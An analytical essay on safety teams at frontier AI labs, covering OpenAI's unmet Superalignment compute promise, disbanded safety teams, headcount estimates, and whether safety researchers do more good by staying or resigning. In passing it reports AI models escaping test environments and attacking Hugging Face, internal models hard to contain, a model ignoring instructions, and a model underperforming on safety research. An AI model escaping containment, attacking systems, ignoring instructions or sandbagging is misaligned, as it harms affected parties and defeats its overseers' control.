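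After Anthropic filed to list its shares, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it a "frustrating company" that does many things that seem in tension with each other. He also noted differences between what the company told investors and what it says elsewhere.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over those four years. No other frontier lab had made as specific a public promise of separate computing power for safety work.

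OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it did not cover computing power the company bought later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would receive 20 units in total, or five a year for four years. If OpenAI's supply then grew to 200 units a year, the team would get 2.5% of that year's supply.

The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. OpenAI closed the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic to lead similar research.

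Although a famous OpenAI co-founder helped lead the team, it had no way to enforce the promise. The company had not published how much computing power the team should receive each quarter, so outsiders could not check whether the company was falling behind.

Other safety researchers left OpenAI around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most work as well as people can. He described those who left as "people sort of individually giving up". His count is an informed estimate from a former employee critical of the company.

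### The later teams

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for AGI. Its economic research moved to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that he had faced problems over what he could publish.

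In September 2024 Sam Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer wrote that the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a company description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If Platformer's description is more accurate, OpenAI lost much less technical research by closing this team than by closing Superalignment.

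The fate of a fourth team, Preparedness, is in dispute. The team tested whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and Calcalist grouped the change with the end of the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams.

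OpenAI denied the Financial Times report about its preparedness team. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior researchers handle separate subjects, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they still form a team.

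The answer matters because risks can combine. A model might fall slightly below OpenAI's danger thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement, yet be dangerous because it can do both. Two specialists working separately could each approve it. Jain could prevent this by reviewing the results together, if she has enough staff to investigate them.

### OpenAI's case for merging safety and research

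OpenAI had already moved towards the second arrangement in July 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

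Chen gave a good practical reason for the change in his memo to staff. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff, who reported the change for WIRED, that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If a lab releases a model every six weeks, a separate team that needs four weeks for its tests has little time left to get changes made.

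The merger could also give safety more power. Glaese can order researchers to stop a training run, which the head of a separate safety team could only request. But she is now responsible for both progress and safety, so she may settle a conflict between the two before anyone above her hears about it. That would work well if she gives safety enough weight, but her superiors would find it hard to tell if she didn't.

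OpenAI has other checks on releases. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence on dangerous abilities and makes recommendations. The company's leaders decide whether to accept them, and the board's safety committee can delay a launch. In 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under the advisory group, whose chair was Sandhini Agarwal, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had by then left that job to become an intern on a healthcare team.

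Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026. Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Even a well-designed committee is weaker when so many people who know its history leave at once. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had quit by October, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

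### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic is the main example of a lab that presents safety as its purpose, but it also has specialist safety teams. They include groups for alignment (making models act as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and safeguards against misuse.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, left release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", Jared Kaplan. Both could block a release, and both were co-founders with very large shareholdings that could gain value from a successful one. Kaplan may still have used that power well, but he was not independent of the company's commercial success. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, whatever rivals did, if its safety measures fell behind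 its models.

The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board is a more independent check, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release. Staff can object by leaving, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Google DeepMind combines the first two arrangements. In August 2024 its researchers described an AGI safety and alignment team that worked on longer-term risks, and another group that was responsible for safety training for current Gemini models. The first group has some protection from product deadlines, while the second can influence Gemini directly. DeepMind has since moved many researchers towards products and changed its chief executive, so the balance between the two may be different now.

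Meta said in a framework published in February 2025 that it would not release a model that senior managers judged to pose a high risk, and would stop developing one they judged to pose a critical risk. But it soon dismissed the safety staff it hired from Virtue AI, and a written rule is of limited use if a company has few people who can tell when a model poses such risks.

xAI's 2025 risk framework planned to make named staff responsible for particular dangers. This makes it clear whom to blame if a risk goes unaddressed, but it is no substitute for a team that can study the problem.

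None of these documents establishes how the labs behave when safety conflicts with a launch date. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one, and the labs do not publish those figures. By October 2026, researchers at several of the labs were asking for a bigger say, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

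### How many people do safety research?

The most useful public estimate by lab comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time technical safety researchers at each organisation, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The summary does not explain how she counted them.

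| Lab | Technical safety researchers, 2025 (LessWrong post) | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | None found |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | More than 40, according to a reader's comment on the post |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 16 working on AGI safety in August 2024 (Kokotajlo); about 200 safety staff in 2026 (Mentat) |
| Meta | 5 | None found |
| xAI | Not listed | Two or three safety staff (Mentat) |

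The two recent figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. A difference in definition is a likelier explanation than a large increase in safety hiring between the counts. The lower figure covers people whose main job is technical research on safety. The higher one may include staff who block abusive users, test products before launch or write policy. These jobs matter, but removing scam accounts from ChatGPT, for example, is not research on how to control more capable models.

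On the narrow definition, safety researchers are a very small part of each company. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected in 2025, when Anthropic had about 2,000 employees, so 40 researchers would be about 2% of its staff. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees in summer 2025, so 15 researchers would be 0.5%.

### Why the counts mislead

Even a careful count of safety research depends on the definition used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method to make AI act as people intend, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, which is why every lab uses it.

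In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) concluded that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one was about deliberately creating flawed models to test safety methods, the approach used in *Sleeper Agents*. None were about limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its developer.

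A lab with 20 people working on interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, and another 60 working on human feedback, could report either 20 or 80 safety researchers, depending on whether it counts the feedback staff. Neither number is wrong, but a lab that wants to look careful has a reason to prefer the larger one.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies gain from each kind of research. Human feedback makes products more useful and reduces embarrassing answers, so labs would probably fund it even if they cared little about long-term risks. The researchers expected less commercial interest in flawed test models or in the risks that arise when AI systems interact. The number of people working on these neglected subjects is therefore more useful for comparing labs than the total number of safety researchers. Published papers are an imperfect guide to those numbers because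 labs may keep some safety research secret for commercial or security reasons.

Job titles such as "member of technical staff" also don't show whether someone works on safety or capabilities. Counts based on online CVs can be unreliable too. Schons and colleagues used keywords and language models to look for machine-learning researchers at consultancies, then tried the method on well-known AI companies. For Anthropic, it produced a central estimate of nine researchers among 2,000 employees, which they called implausibly low. They had designed the method for companies where such researchers are rare, and for Anthropic they had to rely on keywords alone. Identifying safety specialists among those researchers would be even harder.

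Labs now also give part of this research to their own models, so headcount measures effort less well than before. The models are not always dependable, however. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

### Did safety hiring keep up with the boom?

No public data series tracks the number of safety staff at each lab from year to year. The LessWrong post estimates that the number of technical safety researchers across the whole field grew by 21% a year, and a reader compared this with growth of 30% to 40% in capability research. But the estimate cannot show whether the labs' own safety teams grew, because its author assumed that every organisation had always had as many safety researchers as it had in 2025. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 in 2010, the year it opened. Almost all the growth in his total comes from new organisations.

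At OpenAI, the narrow counts suggest that safety research shrank while the company grew. The company had 770 employees in late 2023, so Kokotajlo's original group of 30 would have been about 4% of staff. According to the LessWrong figure, the share was around 0.5% by mid-2025. The estimates come from two people who may have used different definitions, but only a large error would reverse the trend. Some researchers whom OpenAI moved to other teams may have continued similar work without appearing in the later count.

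DeepMind's record looks better, at least until 2024. Its AGI safety and alignment team reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. Zeki estimated that DeepMind's research and engineering staff as a whole grew by 27% a year. Some of the safety team's new members may have come from the merger with Google Brain. The team has not published a comparable figure for the boom.

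There is only one usable count for Anthropic. Zeki estimated that the company's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year. At that rate, a safety group of 40 in 2025 would have needed to reach about 100 a year later to keep its share. Nobody outside the company has published a count showing whether it did.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Safety researchers were therefore probably a shrinking share of employees at both companies, even if their number was rising. However, the figures do not separate safety from other research, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

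The undated newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* compared safety jobs. Anthropic had the most, including engineering jobs on its safeguards team. OpenAI's alignment team had no public vacancies, and the company's other safety advertisements were mainly for conventional computer security. OpenAI may still have been hiring for alignment, because labs can recruit senior researchers privately, as Meta did in 2025.

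There are no public figures comparing the pay of safety and capability researchers at the same lab. Many safety researchers could do capability work, so a lab that paid them much less would risk losing them to other teams. But if they care more about the purpose of their work, they may accept less, as Stern's biologists did to publish. Anthropic's fixed pay levels should produce similar pay for both groups if the company assigns levels in the same way.

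California requires most employers to put salary ranges in job advertisements, so outsiders could compare salaries for safety and capability jobs, though not equity. The two groups could also differ in how much computing power they get. A safety researcher with the same salary as a capability researcher but a tenth of the chips would have good reason to feel less valued.

### Is it good for one lab to attract the safety researchers?

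Anthropic's emphasis on safety appears to have attracted some leading engineers, including Leike, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed him to Anthropic in August 2024. By the LessWrong figures, Anthropic employed 40 of the 90 technical safety researchers at the four labs listed, or 44%. If DeepMind actually had 40 such researchers, Anthropic's share was 40%.

A large group can do work that several small ones cannot. Interpretability researchers need software that records what happens inside a model, and building it for 15 people takes nearly as much work as building it for 40. Members of a bigger group can also check one another's results and train newcomers. Like the star analysts in Groysberg's study who moved with colleagues, safety researchers who join former teammates at Anthropic may do better work than they would have alone elsewhere.

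When safety researchers change labs, the lab they leave loses expertise. Suppose OpenAI has 15 safety researchers, three on each of five risks, and the three who study hacking move to Anthropic. Anthropic's safety group of 40 grows by 7.5%, while OpenAI has no safety researchers left who specialise in hacking. If OpenAI's next model is good at hacking, the lost protection could easily matter more than what the three add at Anthropic, because Anthropic's researchers normally cannot test a rival's unreleased model, let alone delay it.

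Publishing reduces this problem, because OpenAI can use a safety method that Anthropic has described. But someone at OpenAI still has to understand the method, adapt it to a different model and persuade colleagues to give it computing power. A lab with two or three safety staff, as xAI reportedly had, could do this for at most a few methods a year.

Many safety researchers also work outside the frontier labs. The LessWrong post lists about 600 technical safety researchers across companies, universities, charities and governments, and Anthropic's 40 were only 7% of that total. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had 50, more than any lab. Researchers outside the labs can publish more freely, but most depend on the labs for access to unreleased models.

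Not everyone who left OpenAI's safety teams went to Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Schulman joined that company in 2025 after about six months at Anthropic. No public count shows where most departing safety researchers went, and SignalFire's 8 to 1 ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic covers engineers of all kinds.

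Competition for these researchers could help the labs that lose them. If OpenAI wants to keep people who might go to Anthropic, it has a reason to offer them more computing power, freedom to publish and influence over releases. So far it has mostly responded by reorganising its teams, and it has not published what any of those teams received.

Researchers could test the effect of departures by comparing the safety reports labs publish alongside new models. Suppose a lab's reports cover ten kinds of cyberattack before several hacking specialists leave and four afterwards, while the number of biological tests stays the same. That would be good evidence that the departures weakened the lab's checks. If both numbers fell together, faster release schedules would be a more likely cause.

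## Whether safety researchers do more good by staying or by leaving

A lab's safety checks can weaken when safety researchers leave, but some leave because they think those checks have already failed. Others share that worry but stay. Both groups include people who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above one in ten, so they disagree more about how to reduce the danger than about how large it is.

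### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who object to what an organisation does can leave, which he called exit, or protest from within, which he called voice. Managers notice exit because they lose customers or staff, but they may not learn what went wrong. Someone who stays can explain the problem in detail, but managers can ignore the explanation.

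A researcher's protest is harder to ignore when she might leave. Suppose losing her would cost the lab $50 million in delays, and her managers see a one-in-five chance that she will leave if they reject her advice. Rejecting it has an expected cost of $10 million, so they save money by agreeing to a $5 million precaution. If they are sure she will never leave, rejecting her advice costs them nothing. Once she has left, agreeing can no longer prevent the $50 million loss, so she has no leverage unless they fear that others will follow.

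Easy exit can also weaken protest. Hirschman watched Nigeria's state railway lose freight to lorries without improving its service. The customers who cared most about quality switched first, so the railway kept the ones who complained least, and public money covered its losses. A lab could similarly lose its strongest internal critics and face little pressure to improve if its most worried researchers can all find other jobs within a week.

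A dangerous model could harm a safety researcher even after she resigns, whereas a railway customer who switches to lorries no longer has to put up with bad trains. Hirschman thought people in the researcher's position find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they grow more convinced that they must stay to prevent a disaster. He had in mind American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, heard them out and carried on. By settling into the role of internal critic, the officials gave up the threat of resigning publicly.

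### The case for staying

Dario Amodei makes the broadest case for working inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls wondering whether to work in AI at all, and deciding that its risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". For instance, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers add and how they test them. Anyone who could improve those choices therefore has a reason to work for a developer. But most safety researchers, unlike Amodei, can only recommend decisions, not make them.

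Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, makes an argument that does not depend on trusting the lab's leaders. In his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, he imagined a company that cared little about the risk of losing control of its models. He thought about ten concerned employees could still put useful precautions in place, as long as these needed few resources and did not get in their colleagues' way.

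Employees can also study a model before its release, while there is still time to change it.

If a careful researcher leaves, a less careful one may take the job. Suppose she would catch eight of the ten serious faults in a new model and her replacement would catch five. By staying, she stops three more faults from reaching the public, or all eight if the lab would not have replaced her.

### The case for leaving

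Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the argument for staying was driving the race. In a post quoted in the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If people at every lab reason this way, no lab stops. Safety researchers can also speed up the race by making models easier to sell and their lab more attractive to engineers.

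The argument that resigning slows a lab down is also weaker if the lab would replace the researcher who leaves. If she speeds up the lab by 1% and her replacement would speed it up by 0.9%, resigning slows the lab by only 0.1%. But if she excuses her contribution to the race on these grounds, she can't take full credit for the faults she catches, because her replacement might have caught some of them.

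Pay and loyalty may distort a researcher's judgement. Someone with $10 million in unvested shares could lose them if she concluded that her lab should stop training models and acted on that conclusion. Even an honest person might put off reaching it for another year. Geoffrey Hinton gave a related reason for leaving Google in 2023, saying he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was leaving to speak freely, not to protest.

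Some people who leave reach a large audience. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. But the size of the audience is hard to predict. According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days, while Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI had 6 million and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. A researcher who plans to resign in public should probably expect an audience closer to Sharma's than Coxon's.

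### What happens when the objectors leave

Suppose four members of a ten-person team object to a plan, such as releasing a model after only a week of tests. The table shows how the objectors' share of the team changes as they resign.

| | Objectors | Team size | Share who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| One objector leaves | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Three objectors leave | 1 | 7 | 14% |
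| The lab replaces all three with supporters of the plan | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Suppose four members of a ten-person team object to a plan, and three of them resign. Managers can then truthfully report that six of the seven remaining members support the plan, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining objector may also find it harder to speak up alone. If the departures put off worried applicants, the replacements are more likely to be supporters, and the next plan will also meet less resistance.

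A public resignation can still be worth this loss. Suppose four objectors had a 10% chance of getting the plan changed, and after three resign, the last one has a 2% chance. The resignations lower the chance by eight percentage points, so at that lab they do more good than harm only if outside pressure raises it by more than that. They may also affect other labs. If the publicity made each of five rival labs two percentage points more likely to drop a similar plan, the expected gain would be 0.1 plans dropped, compared with a loss of 0.08 at the original lab.

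Leaving is most likely to do more good when the objectors had little hope of winning inside the lab, when they can tell the public something new, and when a regulator, customer or court can act on it. It also helps if some objectors stay. If four people on a team of ten object, one resignation reduces their share only from 40% to 33%, and leaves three people who can confirm what the fourth has said. The second and third resignations hurt the team more and probably attract less attention.

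### OpenAI's exit agreements

Researchers who leave can inform the public only if they are free to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade those who signed it from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, risking shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

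Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, some signed by Altman. About a week after her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

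This changed former employees' legal position as well as what OpenAI said, and they had letters to prove it. It took one person refusing to sign the agreement and a reporter obtaining the documents. Others had signed and left quietly without bringing about the change. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that week because Leike had just resigned and accused it of neglecting safety.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, most from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's risks without retaliation. Several signed anonymously.

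### The petition to pace AI

By 2026, staff could sign a warning alongside their own chief executive. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signers thought labs might soon automate AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development at once. They did not call for a pause or ask their employers to do anything.

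Amodei and Leike of Anthropic signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed it, so signing was hardly dissent for their employees. It was a bolder step at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that predictions of doom and centralised control were more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition.

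The petition probably did not persuade OpenAI and Anthropic by itself. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only a week earlier, and Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to Huxiu. Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted regulators to change the rules because they were losing ground.

Whatever the cause, the companies changed what they said more than what they did. OpenAI spoke of a need to control the pace at some future time. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, went further in a comment beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, asking labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government became involved.

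### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was also leaving the industry. He had worked on pre-training, which meant making models more capable rather than safer. He wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

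In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that his colleagues building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who spoke moderately to the press expressed fear in private. He also argued that no private company should decide alone to build such systems, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

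Coxon's charge of irresponsibility was about taking part in the race at all, not about Anthropic breaking its safety rules. He told Axios that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he feared that the pressure to move quickly could lead teams to cut corners. He also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify carrying on.

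Sources disagree about how long he worked at Anthropic, and so about how much he could have seen there. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised by "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job", in a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Kanchwala says he worked there for four months, but paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Either way, he spent most of the three years he mentioned at OpenAI, which makes him a weak witness to Anthropic's conduct over time, though a few weeks may be enough to learn what his colleagues there feared.

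His timing is better evidence of his sincerity. Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and he left about two months before he would have received any. If his grant was spread evenly over four years, waiting would have given him an eighth of it. Kanchwala notes that researchers who had resigned over safety before him had typically collected their shares first. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which made leaving easier to afford. They also gave him a financial interest in a rival of Anthropic, although he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

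Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

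These replies confirm what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, but not that the beliefs are right, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. They also do not show whether Coxon was right to leave, as Hubinger accepted almost the same description of the danger and stayed.

paddo thinks the posts spread so widely because people still inside the labs backed them up. That is plausible, but the Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and the public was already nervous. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of tests and gained access to real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts.

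### Anthropic's response

On 13 September Amodei told CNN "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The day before, he had called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him saying that even "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. But he did not propose to stop training, which Coxon had suggested the industry might need to do.

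Coxon's resignation can hardly have changed Amodei's mind, because Amodei had signed the petition six weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) traces his change of view to the previous few months and says that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The essay is long and appeared four days after the resignation, so he had probably started it before then, though the uproar may have affected when he published it or how strongly he worded it.

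The essay committed Anthropic to one of the three steps in Amodei's plan, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, access badges and laptops. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes the other two steps as requests to the rest of the industry and to governments. Evaluators with this access could tell the public some of what it now learns only when somebody resigns. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that February, so people have reason to wait for the evaluators' first report before giving the company credit.

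### Pressure inside OpenAI

The best evidence that people can change a lab by staying comes from OpenAI. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits.

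The cancelled donation is a change in how OpenAI's leadership acted, and it cost the political group a lot of money. Backing a bill is closer to a change in the company's stated position, particularly if the company backs it when it may pass anyway.

Researchers have reason to overstate their part in these decisions, and executives have reason to play it down. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions followed from what it saw in its own technology. Other sources said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to the safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission had reportedly opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. A source close to the Trump administration, however, blamed the researchers, complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI. That source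 had little reason to invent an influence they resented, though blaming researchers may have been easier than admitting that the company had changed its mind.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Cancelling it made the public safer if the model was dangerous. But OpenAI might have cancelled it without any pressure from its researchers, because customers would not have wanted an assistant that ignored their instructions.

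On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers, whom the Wall Street Journal named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the Journal's sources alleged the three had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

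All three had written publicly about AI's dangers in the preceding weeks. Korbak lost his job within three weeks of saying, on 11 September, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The timing fits both retaliation and OpenAI's explanation. Pachocki had publicly called for "extreme caution" that September and kept his position, although a chief scientist can say things that a junior colleague may not. To distinguish the two explanations, outsiders would need to know what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed people who had committed similar breaches but had not criticised the company.

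The effect on the researchers who remain may be much the same either way. They can still state their fears on social media, but they have seen what may happen if they take evidence to an outside evaluator without permission. This restricts the kind of protest that could be most useful, because the public has trouble judging a warning that comes without evidence. A formal arrangement like the one Anthropic promised would let researchers show evaluators their results without breaking any rules.

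### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

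This report supports the case for staying, because only people with access to the models could have raised the alarm. It also shows how little outsiders can check, since they could not test the systems the employees described or learn how many staff held each view.

In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

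Six days later Amodei went further and disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Delaying training changed what Anthropic was doing, even though it meant losing ground to competitors, and it was closer to what Coxon had wanted than anything the company had done in September. But Amodei would also have seen the test results that frightened the staff, and he could have ordered the delay because of them even if no employee had complained.

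His new essay also proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress adopted them, a lab could slow down without fearing that its rivals would keep going at full speed.

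### Do safety researchers have as much leverage?

Curi argues that top researchers can challenge executives because they are so hard to replace, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them. This matches Hirschman's account of how the threat of exit works. But the strength of that threat depends on how much a departure would hurt the lab. The next model may be months late if the person running a large training run resigns, but a safety researcher's resignation may not delay it, and may even lead to an earlier release if she had been asking for more tests.

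Scarcity therefore helps safety researchers less than it helps capability researchers. Perhaps only a few dozen people can do a particular kind of safety research, but a lab that does not need the work to ship a product can let them go. OpenAI parted with three researchers at once, at least two of whom worked on safety and alignment, after spending heavily the year before to retain its technical staff. It may have thought the breach too serious to overlook, but it evidently also thought it could manage without them.

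Safety researchers gain leverage when capability researchers agree with them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 15 of whom work on safety. If all 15 leave, the lab loses 1.5% of its research staff. If one in ten of the others leaves too, it loses more than 110 people, including some who know how to train its next model. Coxon worked on pre-training, and the petition's signers included chief scientists at three frontier companies. Their support probably did more to protect safety researchers than the scarcity of safety skills did.

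A safety researcher could also threaten to do capability work for a rival. That threat is weak if she thinks capability work is dangerous, since her managers can guess that she would not carry it out.

Legislation could make safety skills more valuable to a lab. If a company had to pass an independent audit before releasing a model, losing the people who prepare for the audit would delay the launch, just as losing a training specialist would. The audit bill OpenAI backed in California could therefore affect how much its own safety staff can demand.

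Wealth also affects how credible a researcher's threat to resign is. A researcher who has already sold millions of dollars in shares can afford to resign, and her managers know it. But she may have far more in unvested shares, which makes her managers doubt that she will.

### What would settle the matter

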